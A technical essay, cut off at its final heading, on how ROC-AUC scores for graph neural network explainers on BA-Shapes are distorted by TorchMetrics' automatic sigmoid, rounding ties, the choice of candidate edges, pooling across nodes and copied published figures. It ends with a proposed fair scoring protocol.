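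Users had noticed the loss of information earlier. *Sigmoid function in PrecisionRecallCurve leads to information loss*, by djdameln, the maintainer of the anomaly-detection library Anomalib, compares two versions of TorchMetrics' precision–recall curve, which uses the same preparation step as ROC-AUC. Version 0.10.3 left the scores unchanged, while version 0.11.1 applied the sigmoid. With six scores from 12 to 17, the newer version still found the right curve, but the cut-offs it returned all appeared as 1.0000. With scores from 22 to 27, every sigmoid output was exactly 1 and the curve collapsed to a single cut-off. The labels in both examples correspond to a ROC-AUC of 8/9, or about 0.889, which saturation would reduce to 0.5.

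The changed cut-offs were a problem for Anomalib even without saturation, because it uses them to decide which samples to flag. djdameln asked for the sigmoid to be optional. Anomalib now has its own version of the precision–recall curve that leaves the scores unchanged.

### Batches that get different treatment

Evaluators often pass scores to a metric in batches, for example one explained node at a time. *BinaryPrecisionRecallCurve computes wrong value if used with logits*, a report on TorchMetrics 1.3.0, describes how the class that accepts batches checked each one separately. The class applied the sigmoid only to batches with a score outside 0 to 1, then combined all the batches into one curve. The function that takes all scores in a single call seemed to work correctly.

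This error is more serious than rounding because it can reverse the order of two edges. The following example pools two nodes, each with one ground-truth edge and one background edge.

| Edge | Absolute gradient | Value after separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Node A, ground truth | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Node A, background | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Node B, ground truth | 1.2 | 0.769 |
| Node B, background | 0.05 | 0.512 |

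The raw gradients have a ROC-AUC of 1. After the separate checks, node B's background edge outranks node A's ground-truth edge, which lowers the pooled ROC-AUC to 0.75. If both nodes had been in the same batch, all four edges would have gone through the sigmoid and the score would have stayed at 1. The result therefore depends on the batch size, and 64-bit arithmetic would not change that.

The bug report lists three possible fixes. TorchMetrics could stop documenting the class as accepting logits, stop deciding automatically whether to apply a sigmoid, or apply the sigmoid to earlier batches once a later batch needs it. The reporter preferred the second, although it would break existing code. The third is difficult when the class uses fixed cut-offs, because it then doesn't keep individual scores.

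The same guess affects measures that classify each score as positive or negative. *BinaryAccuracy() sometimes gives incorrect answers due to non-deterministic sigmoiding* (idc9, 2023) uses the example of a logit of 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 and should count as a positive prediction at a cut-off of 0.5. Because the logit was between 0 and 1, TorchMetrics treated it as a probability and counted it as negative.

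### PyG's function for comparing explanations with the ground truth

PyG users can trigger the automatic sigmoid without calling TorchMetrics themselves. PyG's function *groundtruth_metrics* compares an explanation with the labelled edges. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.basic* shows that, in version 2.5.0, the function flattens the explanation into one list, converts the ground truth to binary labels and passes both to TorchMetrics. It does not check or rescale the explanation's values. A single gradient below 0 or above 1 therefore makes TorchMetrics apply the sigmoid to every edge's value in that call.

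This means that TorchMetrics may apply the sigmoid to some explainers in a comparison but not to others. GNNExplainer's mask values lie between 0 and 1, so TorchMetrics ranks them unchanged. Signed results from Integrated Gradients will usually include a negative value, which triggers the sigmoid. Saliency, which uses absolute values by default, triggers it only for nodes where some gradient is larger than 1. Any resulting ties raise or lower the scores of the gradient methods only. There may be few ties, since at T = 1 they mainly involve gradients below about 10⁻⁷ or above 16.6, but the output doesn't show how many there were.

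The function also returns accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, all at a default cut-off of 0.5. For absolute gradients, these can change far more than ROC-AUC. If all of a node's gradients lie between 0 and 1, only edges with gradients of at least about 0.5 count as selected. If one gradient reaches 1.2, the sigmoid raises practically every nonzero gradient above 0.5, and those edges all count as selected. With six house edges among 739 candidates, all with nonzero gradients, recall would rise to 1 and precision would be about 0.008.

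PyTorch Geometric's tests would probably not reveal these effects. In version 2.6.1, they call the function with random masks between 0 and 1, which never trigger the sigmoid, and one test checks only that each result lies between 0 and 1. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 caused entirely by ties would pass that check.

### The state of both libraries in 2026

One TorchMetrics class, the one for precision–recall curves, now lets users turn off the sigmoid by setting *normalization* to *None*, as described in Lightning AI's *Precision Recall Curve*. According to Lightning AI's *Changelog*, version 1.8.1 of August 2025 fixed an "unintended sigmoid normalization" in this class. The class still applies the sigmoid by default and, according to the documentation, still does so batch by batch.

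The fix does not appear to extend to ROC-AUC. Lightning AI's documentation lists no comparable setting for either the ROC-AUC class or the function that PyG calls. The changelog has no entry through version 1.9.0 (March 5, 2026) for the saturation that zbingsong reported.

The PyTorch Geometric 2.7.0 documentation for *torch_geometric.explain* still includes *groundtruth_metrics*, with a warning that the module as a whole may not be stable. The 2026 release notes for version 2.8 list no change to the explanation metrics, so the behaviour of version 2.5.0 has probably persisted.

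Users can avoid the sigmoid by keeping their scores between 0 and 1. For absolute gradients, dividing by the largest value is enough, because division barely affects the relative differences between small numbers. Users who add the scores for an edge's two directions have to divide after adding (the Captum tutorial divides before), or the sums could exceed 1 and trigger the sigmoid again. Negative gradients stay negative after division, so users can instead replace signed gradients with their ranks divided by the number of edges, giving tied edges the same rank. When pooling several nodes, users have to apply the same divisor or a single ranking to all of them, or the order of edges from different nodes will change.

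## The BA-Shapes experiment and the scores published for the same explainers

Ying and colleagues published the first BA-Shapes scores in 2019. Their gradient baseline, Grad, scored 0.882. GNNExplainer scored 0.925, and a method based on the attention weights that some GNNs learn for edges scored 0.815. Later papers compared new explainers with the same 0.882 score. In 2022, Wang and colleagues showed that post-processing alone could move a gradient score on this benchmark anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0.

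### The gradient baseline and its reuse

The 2019 paper describes Grad only as the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the edge weights and node features. Wang and colleagues reported the absolute value and the sigmoid with T = 1 three years later, after examining the published code.

Grad's score contributes to the paper's main claim, that GNNExplainer outperforms the alternatives by 17.1% on average over four synthetic benchmarks. This figure matches the average relative difference between GNNExplainer's scores and those of the two baselines. On BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer leads Grad by 0.043, or 4.9% in relative terms. Ying and colleagues also had a theoretical objection to gradients, which was that with discrete inputs such as edges, a gradient can be very large but only over a very small interval, so it may be a poor measure of the effect of removing an edge. Grad's lower score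 seemed to support this objection.

According to Wang and colleagues, Luo and colleagues reused Grad's score of 0.882 in 2020. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) gives the same BA-Shapes scores for Grad and GNNExplainer, and its scores for both methods on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid also match the 2019 figures to three decimals. Six such matches would be very unlikely if anyone had retrained the networks, so the values are almost certainly copies. The paper concludes that its own method "significantly outperforms Grad". Its method scored 0.902 on BA-Shapes, 0.020 higher than Grad, but Grad's score depends on how someone else processed the gradients of a different network.

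### The sweep over thresholds and temperatures

Wang and colleagues needed gradient scores because they were proposing their own gradient-based explainer, KEC. KEC fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour around the input graph and uses that model's gradients as the explanation. To compare KEC with GNNExplainer by ROC-AUC, they first tried to reproduce the published scores.

They trained a three-layer network with the architecture from the 2019 code, which joins the outputs of all three layers and passes them to a final linear layer. Its test accuracy was 94%, whereas Ying and colleagues reported at least 95% for their node-classification networks. For BA-Shapes they followed earlier work and explained every fifth node from 400 up to 700. That makes 60 nodes, although they give 80 in the caption of their faithfulness table. If the nodes are numbered house by house, the explained nodes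 all have the same position in their five-node houses.

For each node, they extracted the surrounding neighbourhood and differentiated the logit of the predicted class, whereas the 2019 code differentiated the log-probability. They then varied the threshold t, and varied the sigmoid temperature T from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁵. Some of the gradients, in 32-bit arithmetic, were as small as 10⁻⁸. The resulting ROC-AUC scores for the saliency map ranged from 0.5 to 1.0.

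### Rounding rather than overflow

Wang and colleagues blamed "numerical instability" in the sigmoid, writing that at T = 1, with 32-bit numbers, tiny gradients "will overflow". They were right to suspect the arithmetic, but the problem isn't overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the number format (above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 32-bit numbers). With a gradient of 10⁻⁸ and T = 1, no number in the calculation exceeds 2.

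Overflow would not occur at the lowest temperature either. At T = 10⁻¹⁸, a gradient of 1 gives x = 10¹⁸, which a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. The term exp(−x) rounds to zero and the sigmoid returns 1. A negative gradient could cause an overflow because exp(−x) would be enormous, but taking the absolute value first prevents this.

Rounding explains the low scores better. At T = 1, the sigmoid of a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to 0.5, the same value as for a gradient of zero. At T = 10⁻¹⁸, the sigmoid rounds to 1 for every gradient above about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, including those of 10⁻⁸. If no candidate edge has a gradient of exactly zero, all the edges then tie and the ROC-AUC is 0.5, however well the gradients ranked them. A threshold above the largest gradient also gives 0.5. Temperatures between these extremes preserve more of the order, as in the seven-edge example.

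A more carefully written sigmoid would still return 0.5 for a gradient of 10⁻⁸ at T = 1, because that is the correct 32-bit result. Such a rewrite could help if the problem were overflow.

### What a score of 1.0 implies

Ties can raise a ROC-AUC of A to at most (1 + A)/2, so a processed score of exactly 1 is possible only if the unprocessed gradient magnitudes also scored 1. If the published 1.0 was rounded to one decimal, the processed score was at least 0.95 and the magnitudes scored at least 0.90. If it is accurate to two decimals, the magnitudes scored at least 0.99. In either case, this network's absolute gradients ranked the house edges very well before any threshold or sigmoid was applied.

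This conclusion assumes that the threshold came after the absolute value. Wang and colleagues state that order when they describe their remedy, but when they describe the sweep they mention only "thresholding gradients". If the code had instead zeroed every signed gradient below t, it would have removed all the negative gradients, and the bound would apply to the signed ranking. The signed gradients would then have ranked the edges almost perfectly, but the magnitudes could have scored much worse, for example if some background edges had large negative gradients.

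The 2019 score is uncertain for the same reason. If rounding in the sigmoid produced some ties, the gradient magnitudes behind the 0.882 could have had a score anywhere from 0.764 to 1 before the sigmoid was applied. A perfect ranking would fall to 0.882 if 23.6% of pairs became ties. With six house edges per node, this would happen if an average of about 1.4 of them had gradients small enough to round to 0.5, as all the background edges did. Small gradients were more likely in the 2019 code because it used log-probability gradients, which shrink as a network becomes more confident.

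There is no direct evidence that this happened. Grad may instead have ranked some house edges low on the 2019 network. Scoring that network's unprocessed magnitudes would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues could not load the saved networks in newer versions of PyTorch and PyG, so they trained their own.

### The remedy and its limits

Wang and colleagues proposed two steps to make the scores fairer. First, they looked for the smallest threshold that kept the ROC-AUC relatively stable across all temperatures, and chose 10⁻³. Then they reported the average ROC-AUC over temperatures from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁵. They applied both steps to saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, KEC and a linear approximation of the network, but left the outputs of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer unchanged.

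Averaging over temperatures is better than picking the temperature with the best score, and it treats KEC the same as the rival gradient methods. However, the average depends on an arbitrary temperature range. After the threshold, every remaining gradient is at least 0.001. At any temperature below about 6 × 10⁻⁵, the sigmoid scores of these gradients all round to 1 and every other edge gets 0.5, so the saliency map becomes a binary mask. With one temperature for each power of ten, this happens at 14 of the 24 temperatures. At T = 10⁵, rounding instead removes gradients below about 0.01, ten times the chosen threshold.

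Suppose a node has six house edges with absolute gradients of 0.1, 300 background edges at 0.05, and 433 background edges below 0.001. Ranking the edges by absolute gradient puts the house edges first, for a ROC-AUC of 1. After processing, the score is still 1 at temperatures of 0.01 and above, but at 0.001 and below the house edges tie with the 300 background edges and the score falls to 0.795. The average score over a range of temperatures therefore depends on where the range starts.

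| Temperatures in the average, one per power of ten | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁵ | 0.864 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁵ | 0.912 |
| 10⁻² to 10⁵ | 1 |

The averages in the actual experiment probably depended less on the range, because Wang and colleagues chose their threshold to keep the scores stable. But at the lowest temperatures, the score is exactly that of a binary mask of edges with gradients of at least 0.001. If the score is about the same at all other temperatures, the average is also close to the mask's score. The average then mainly reflects how many house and background edges pass the threshold, and depends little on how the gradients rank edges on the same side of the threshold.

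Stability is also a weak criterion for choosing a threshold, because the most stable threshold is one above every gradient, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5 at any temperature. Choosing the smallest stable threshold avoids this extreme but still requires judging what counts as stable. A threshold of 10⁻³ that suits one network may not suit another whose logits are ten times as large, or another explainer whose scores have a different scale.

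Wang and colleagues called the mapping from gradients to probabilities "not robust" and wrote that it "should be replaced in the future". The scikit-learn function they used accepts unprocessed magnitudes, so computing ROC-AUC does not require the sigmoid.

### Published scores for the same explainers

GNNExplainer's values don't need a sigmoid applied afterwards, but its published scores on BA-Shapes also vary widely. Wang and colleagues got 99% for it after retraining the network, compared with the original 92.5%. Li and colleagues reported 0.742 in 2023. Many of the other published values are copies, as the table shows. Besides the papers already discussed, the table includes *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) and *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (2022), which each introduced a new explainer.

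| Source | Gradient | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Origin of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, 2019 | 0.882 | 0.925 | – | Computed |
| Luo and colleagues, 2020 | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.963 | PGExplainer computed; the others match 2019 |
| *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, 2021 | 0.882 | 0.925 | – | Match 2019 |
| *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, 2021 | – | 0.925 | 0.963 | Match earlier papers |
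| *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, 2022 | – | 0.925 | 0.963 | Copied, as the paper states |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.99 | – | Recomputed on a retrained network |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | – | 0.742 ± 0.006 | 0.974 ± 0.005 | Reported as averages over ten seeds |

Five papers give 0.925 for GNNExplainer, but the figure comes from a single measurement that was copied. The table's only other values for GNNExplainer are 0.99 and 0.742, one higher and one lower. Copying also makes comparisons uneven. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* compares the 0.999 scored by its new method, TAGE, with a copied 0.963 for PGExplainer. The paper adds that some re-implementations of PGExplainer also reach 0.999, so it claims only that TAGE is on par with the older methods.

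Different measures with similar names are easy to confuse. Ying and colleagues called their ROC-AUC "explanation accuracy". *GANExplainer* (2023) uses the same phrase for how well the network's predictions hold up when it is given only the top-ranked edges. On BA-Shapes, this accuracy rises from 0.7941 to 0.9118 for GNNExplainer as the explanation grows, and one value in between, 0.8824, happens to round to Grad's 0.882. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* reports both ROC-AUC and a separate accuracy. GNNExplainer trails PGExplainer there by 0.038 in ROC-AUC but by 0.203 in accuracy (0.729 against 0.932).

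### Why the scores differ

Random variation between runs of the explainer is unlikely to account for the gap between 0.742 and 0.925, which is about 30 times the standard deviation of 0.006 that Li and colleagues report. However, if all ten runs explained the same trained network, that standard deviation does not include variation between networks.

In their results for Tree-Cycles, where the planted pattern is a six-node cycle, GNNExplainer scored 0.540 and PGExplainer 0.574, compared with earlier scores of 0.948 and 0.987. Two quite different explainers are unlikely to have failed for separate reasons, so the cause is more likely something they shared, such as the trained network, the edge labels or the choice of candidate edges. On BA-Shapes, however, GNNExplainer's score fell while PGExplainer's rose slightly, from 0.963 to 0.974. A shared change could still be responsible if it affects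 one method more than the other, but GNNExplainer's own settings are also a plausible cause.

Those settings varied between papers. Ying and colleagues trained each GNNExplainer mask for 100 to 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, a size penalty of 0.005 and another penalty based on the graph's structure. Wang and colleagues used PyG's implementation with mostly default settings, and their timing table lists 100 steps. The graphs may also have differed, because the base graph, attachment points and extra edges in BA-Shapes are random.

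None of these papers changes one factor at a time, so the published numbers cannot show how much each factor contributed. A useful test would run both implementations of GNNExplainer on the same trained network and the same candidate edges, then repeat the comparison with several retrained networks.

### Replications of PGExplainer

PGExplainer has received more attention from replicators. Reviewers of the original paper asked Luo and colleagues to make sure others could reproduce the work. Lars Holdijk and colleagues later rewrote the method in PyTorch for a replication study. Their graph networks differed from the originals, so any change in the scores could come from the networks as well as the explainer.

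Later results are mixed. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* recomputed scores on BA-Shapes and on BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs. It found PGExplainer less promising than in the original paper, and noted that a reproducibility study had found something similar. Yet the re-implementations mentioned in *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* score higher on BA-Shapes than the original did.

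Wang and colleagues used the code by Holdijk and colleagues and fixed a few bugs in how it handled unusual cases. They trained PGExplainer on all BA-Shapes nodes together because this gave a slightly better ROC-AUC. That choice used the ground-truth labels, so it favours PGExplainer in the comparison, though probably only slightly. Choosing a favourable temperature for gradients is the same kind of selection.

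### Gradient scores since the sweep

The survey's results already gave some reason to doubt that gradients are a weak baseline. GNN-LRP, which traces a prediction back along paths through the network, had the highest score on BA-Shapes. According to the survey, GNN-GI, which multiplies gradients along such paths by the input, is competitive overall with both GNN-LRP and GNNExplainer.

He and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025 after reviewing earlier comparisons, describing saliency maps as a consistently strong baseline that often outperforms more sophisticated methods. They suggest that one reason for this on real data is that GNNExplainer mostly follows the sign of each gradient and is insensitive to its size, so it may discard information. Their experiments measure how similar explanations are to one another, so they provide no new ROC-AUC for BA-Shapes.

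*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports new edge pertinence scores for several gradient methods. These scores cannot be compared with the ROC-AUC values above, but the differences between methods are informative.

| Method | Edge pertinence, one task | Edge pertinence, another task |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.63 ± 0.21 | 0.59 ± 0.29 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.83 ± 0.25 | 0.97 ± 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 ± 0.25 | 0.98 ± 0.03 |
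| GNNExplainer | 0.54 ± 0.21 | 0.60 ± 0.22 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value, so for an edge with a weight of 1, the result is the gradient itself, with its sign. Captum's Saliency function returns the gradient's absolute value by default. If the study used edge weights of 1 and the default settings, the first two rows show the same gradients with and without their signs, and the gap of 0.38 on the second task comes entirely from that difference. Running Saliency again with *abs=False* would test this.

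## How the choice of edges and the pooling of nodes change the score

ROC-AUC can change even when every edge keeps its score, because evaluators choose which edges to include and whether to compare edges from different explained nodes. Either choice can change the result by several tenths.

### Adding easy background edges

Start with P ground-truth edges, B background edges and a ROC-AUC of A. An evaluator then adds N background edges that every ground-truth edge outranks. The original pairs still contribute A × P × B points, and the new pairs are all wins, so they contribute P × N. The number of pairs is now P × (B + N). P cancels out, which gives

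A′ = (A × B + N) / (B + N) = 1 − (1 − A) × B / (B + N)

If an explainer scores 0.6 with 100 background edges, adding 900 easy ones raises its score to (60 + 900)/1,000, or 0.96, even though it ranks the original edges as before. The chance baseline, which is the average score of an explainer that orders the original edges at random, rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

If the ground-truth edges don't all outrank the added edges, the new score is the average of A and the ROC-AUC against the added edges alone, weighted by B and N. For example, if every ground-truth edge ties with all 900 added edges, a score of 0.6 falls to 0.51.

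### Edges that cannot affect the prediction

An edge too far from a node to affect its prediction has a gradient of exactly zero, so ranking by magnitude places any house edge with a nonzero gradient above it. Scoring the whole graph instead of the node's computation graph therefore adds many background edges that are easy to rank correctly.

Luo and colleagues list 4,110 edges for the whole BA-Shapes graph, and Wang and colleagues counted an average of 739 per computation graph. If both groups counted edges in the same way, an average of 3,371 edges lie outside a node's computation graph. Including them would raise a score of 0.6 to about 0.93, and would raise the score of a random ordering of the edges inside from 0.5 to about 0.91.

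The sign convention also matters more when the score covers the whole graph. If one of the six house edges has a negative gradient, it ranks by signed value below all 3,371 edges outside the computation graph. A score of 0.6 within the computation graph would then rise only to about 0.79 over the whole graph.

Learned explainers would not get the same benefit. PGExplainer computes an edge's score from the vectors of the edge's two nodes and of the explained node, so it can give a distant edge a high score. If GNNExplainer ran on the whole graph, the mask values of distant edges would not affect the prediction, so only the penalties would change them. A comparison over the whole graph would therefore favour absolute gradients for a reason unrelated to finding the house.

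Even "the three-hop neighbourhood" can refer to different sets of edges. A subgraph made of all edges among nodes within three hops includes edges between two nodes that are both three hops away, although a three-layer network cannot carry messages along those edges to the explained node. Conversely, in GNNs that divide messages according to each node's number of edges, an edge from a boundary node to a node outside the neighbourhood can have a nonzero gradient, because it changes the boundary node's divisor.

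### Which edges the studies count

Wang and colleagues state that they extract the k-hop neighbourhood of the explained node and compute ROC-AUC on its edges. Ying and colleagues do not specify their candidate edges in the main text. The training algorithm in the *Supplementary Material* to the PGExplainer paper first extracts each node's computation graph. Luo and colleagues probably scored the edges of that graph, though they do not say so. The PGExplainer code in DIG, a library for deep learning on graphs, also restricts the edges to a neighbourhood, three hops wide by default.

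When a network classifies whole graphs, there is usually no such region to extract, so every edge is a natural candidate. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023) computed an edge-level ROC-AUC for this kind of task in *Towards Self-Interpretable Graph-Level Anomaly Detection*. In one of their synthetic datasets, normal graphs contain one or two houses and anomalous graphs three or four, and the edges of all the houses are ground truth. The same explainer could score higher on a benchmark with a larger base graph, because there would be more background edges.

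Counting every house makes sense there, because the number of houses determines the label. For a single node in BA-Shapes, it is less clear whether to count a neighbouring house in the computation graph. Luo and colleagues count all motif edges as positive, which could include the neighbouring house's edges. For example, a computation graph might have 739 candidate edges, of which six belong to the node's own house and 12 to two other houses. Suppose an explainer finds exactly the right house, ranking its six edges at the top and all other edges at random. Its ROC-AUC is 1 if the 12 edges count as background, but averages 0.667 if they count as ground truth.

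A measure based on a fixed number of selected edges, K, is less sensitive to the candidate set, because adding background edges that score below the top K does not change how many motif edges are selected. *Parametric Generative Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2024) compares the top K edges with the motif, and uses no K below five because a smaller selection could not cover the motif. A fixed percentage, however, selects more edges as the candidate set grows. Wang and colleagues kept the top 13.5% of PGExplainer's edges to get about 100 of 739, and the same percentage of 4,110 would be about 555.

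### Dropping edges with a score of zero

Evaluation code can also shrink the candidate set by accident. If it stores thresholded gradients in a matrix and then reads back only the nonzero entries, it drops every edge below the threshold instead of keeping those edges tied at zero. Wang and colleagues describe setting tiny gradients to zero, not removing them.

The following examples have six house edges and 733 background edges, and the threshold sets 700 of the background edges to zero.

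| House edges that pass the threshold | ROC-AUC, zeros kept | ROC-AUC, zeros dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Five, each above 22 of the 33 remaining background edges | 0.900 | 0.667 |
| One, above all 33 | 0.565 | 1 |
| None | 0.477 | undefined |

In the first row, dropping the zeros removes 700 background edges that the five house edges had correctly outranked. In the second row, it removes the five house edges that the explainer missed, and the remaining one gets a perfect score. The sigmoid turns zeros into 0.5, so code that drops zeros after it removes nothing.

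### Pooling edges from several nodes

The next example compares a pooled AUC with a per-node AUC (the average of the nodes' separate AUCs) for two nodes, each with one ground-truth edge and one background edge.

| | Absolute gradient | Divided by the node's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1, ground truth | 1 | 1 |
| Node 1, background | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Node 2, ground truth | 0.001 | 1 |
| Node 2, background | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
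| **Per-node AUC** | 1 | 1 |
| **Pooled AUC** | 0.75 | 1 |

Each node's ground-truth edge scores above its own background edge, so the per-node AUC is 1. Pooling adds two comparisons between the nodes. Node 1's ground-truth edge scores above node 2's background edge, but node 2's ground-truth edge, at 0.001, scores below node 1's background edge, at 0.1. Three of the four pairs are therefore ranked correctly, and the pooled AUC is 0.75.

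The problem grows with the number of nodes. If n nodes have the same numbers of ground-truth and background edges, only one pair in n compares edges of the same node. For the 60 BA-Shapes nodes that Wang and colleagues explained, that would be 1.7% of pairs. If the nodes' scales differ so much that all of one node's edges always outrank all of another's, half of the comparisons between nodes are wins. An explainer with a perfect ranking at every node then has a pooled AUC of

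½ + 1/(2n)

which is 0.75 for two nodes and about 0.508 for 60.

Pooling can also raise a score. For example, one node might have six house edges and 14 background edges, all with a gradient of 0.5, and another might have six house edges and 994 background edges, all with a gradient of 0.01. The AUC for each node is 0.5, because all its edges have the same gradient. The pooled AUC is 0.743, because the node with larger gradients also has a larger share of house edges. This could happen in networks that average messages, where each edge tends to have more weight in a small neighbourhood.

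Comparing edges across nodes means judging whether one edge matters more to its node than another edge matters to a different node. Someone reading the explanation of a single prediction never needs this comparison. Yet Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they pooled nodes, and neither do Ying and colleagues in their main text.

### Why gradients suffer more than masks

Gradients have no common scale across nodes because they vary with the network's confidence and the size of its logits. In a mask, by contrast, the top edges are likely to have similar values for most nodes. GNNExplainer, for example, tends to push the values of supporting edges towards 1 regardless of the size of their gradients. PGExplainer scores the edges of all nodes with a single trained network, which probably makes its values even more comparable across nodes.

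Keeping scores between 0 and 1 doesn't by itself prevent pooling from changing the AUC. Mask values of 0.9 and 0.6 at one node and 0.4 and 0.2 at another would give the same pooled AUC of 0.75. Applying a sigmoid to the four gradients in the table also leaves the pooled AUC unchanged, because it preserves their order.

### Rescaling each node

Dividing each node's gradients by the largest of them restores the pooled AUC to 1 in the two-node example. This keeps the ranking within each node but can change the order of edges from different nodes, because the divisors differ. With signed gradients, the divisor should be the largest magnitude, since dividing by a negative maximum would reverse the node's ranking.

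This rescaling does not always remove the problem. Suppose node 2 instead had two ground-truth edges at 1 and 0.05 and a background edge at 0.01. Its ranking is perfect and its maximum is already 1, but the edge at 0.05 ranks below node 1's background edge at 0.1, so the pooled AUC is 0.833. Rescaling also gives every node a top score of 1, even one whose gradients are just rounding noise around 10⁻¹².

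Replacing gradients with their ranks, divided by the number of candidate edges, works only if the nodes have similar numbers of candidates. In a perfect ranking of 50 edges, the lowest of six house edges gets 45/50, or 0.90. In a perfect ranking of 739 edges, the highest background edge gets 733/739, or 0.992, so it ranks above that house edge when the nodes are pooled. Averaging per-node scores avoids comparing edges from different nodes.

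However, it does not undo the effect of a threshold shared by all nodes. A magnitude threshold of 0.01 would set both of node 2's gradients in the table to zero, which would lower node 2's score to 0.5 and the per-node AUC to 0.75. An evaluator who wants the threshold to adapt to each node has to rescale the gradients before applying the threshold.

### How image tools handle the same choice

The same question arises in image segmentation, where pixels take the place of edges and images take the place of nodes. According to TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.segmentation.seg_binary_auroc*, the convention in research on detecting unfamiliar objects in images is to compute one ROC-AUC per image and average the scores. It also describes this method as behaving better than flattening all pixels into one list when images vary in size or in their share of positive pixels.

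However, the code computes one ROC-AUC for each batch and weights it by the number of images in the batch, so it scores images separately only if each batch contains only one image. If we treat each of the two nodes from the table as an image, the score would be 1 with a batch size of one and 0.75 with a batch size of two.

Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations of images, tables and time series, computes a separate ROC-AUC for each input and aggregates them only on request. By default it divides the attributions by their maximum, which does not change the score for a single input. InterpretDL also compares one flattened explanation with one mask. For precision and recall, it sets the cut-off to a fraction of the explanation's maximum, so that even an explanation with small values has some above the cut-off.

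Pooling also avoids averaging scores that rest on different amounts of data and different class balances, which is why nicetoolbox pools all frames in a group. A node with one ground-truth edge and one background edge can only score 0, ½ or 1, but in a plain average it counts as much as a node with 4,398 such pairs. Weighting each node's score by its number of pairs would address this without comparing edges across nodes, but nodes with large neighbourhoods would then dominate the result.

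### Nodes with only one kind of edge

ROC-AUC is undefined for a node whose candidate edges are all ground truth or all background, because there are no pairs of ground-truth and background edges to compare and the formula divides zero by zero. A node far from any house has no ground-truth edges. A node can have only ground-truth edges in a one-layer network, where the top node of a house may have just its two roof edges as candidates.

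The best treatment is to leave such nodes out of the average and report how many there were. Luo and colleagues did something similar with MUTAG, scoring only the mutagenic molecules because the others contain no explicit motif. One Rust library documented on Docs.rs returns NaN ("not a number") when only one class is present. A single NaN makes an ordinary average NaN too, so the evaluator has to handle these cases explicitly.

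Replacing undefined scores with a number would hide that they are undefined. If 50 nodes score 0.9 and 10 have undefined scores, the average is 0.9 without those 10, 0.833 if each counts as 0.5, and 0.75 if each counts as 0.

A pooled AUC is defined as long as the pool contains both kinds of edge. A node without a house adds only background edges to the pool. If their gradients are large, these edges rank above house edges from other nodes and lower the pooled score, even though the benchmark has no correct explanation for that node.

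## A fair protocol for scoring gradient explainers

ROC-AUC needs only a ranking, and raw gradients already provide one. A fair protocol therefore omits most of the usual processing and fixes the remaining choices before anyone sees a score.

### The procedure

1. Choose the network output and the sign convention in advance. To show that an explainer finds evidence for a prediction, differentiate the log-odds of the predicted class and rank edges by signed value. To show that it finds the edges the network is sensitive to, rank them by magnitude. Trying several conventions and keeping the best score would favour gradients over methods that have only one.
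2. Compute the gradients in 64-bit arithmetic and pass the raw values to an exact ROC-AUC function. Leave out the sigmoid, which can only add ties, and the threshold, which discards part of the ranking.
3. Treat learned masks in the same way, by ranking the numbers m(e) that the explainer adjusts, before the sigmoid turns them into mask values.
4. List the candidate edges of each explained node once and use that list for every explainer. Otherwise, a method can gain simply from having more easy background edges.
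5. Compute one ROC-AUC per node and average the results, because gradients have no common scale across nodes. Leave out nodes where the score is undefined, and report how many there were.
6. Report the share of tied pairs, and the uncertainty over both nodes and retrained networks.

For the first step, the log-odds of class c are best calculated directly from the logits:

log-odds = z_c − log Σ exp(z_k), summing over all classes k other than c

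Calculating them from the probability p fails for very confident networks, because p rounds to 1 and log(p/(1−p)) becomes infinite.

The whole calculation, including the network's forward pass, has to use 64-bit precision. Converting 32-bit gradients to 64-bit afterwards cannot remove the rounding errors that arose when large terms cancelled. If the 32-bit and 64-bit runs give different scores, part of the 32-bit ranking came from rounding error.

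Ranking edges by their mask values before the sigmoid matters when m(e) is large. The sigmoid turns both 17 and 20 into exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so edges with those values would tie. The order can also matter when an evaluator averages the two directions of an edge. Suppose one edge has m(e) values of 6 and −2, and another has 1 and 1. The first edge has the higher average before the sigmoid (2 against 1) but the lower average afterwards (0.56 against 0.73). The evaluator should choose the averaging rule in advance too.

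The share of tied pairs shows how much a score depends on giving ties half credit. If a share t of the pairs tie, breaking those ties differently could move the ROC-AUC by at most t/2 in either direction. This limit is 0.005 when 1% of pairs tie but 0.2 when 40% tie, and in the latter case the second decimal of the score means little.

Scores for nodes in the same network are not independent, so explaining more nodes does not show how the result would vary with another network. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a 2021 paper by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, repeats the whole experiment ten times by default, which is a reasonable minimum. An evaluator can average the node scores within each network and calculate a 95% interval from the ten averages. The interval extends about 0.72 times their standard deviation on either side of their mean. To compare two explainers,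 it is better to calculate the interval for the difference between their scores on the same networks, because some networks are harder to explain than others.

### The temperature test

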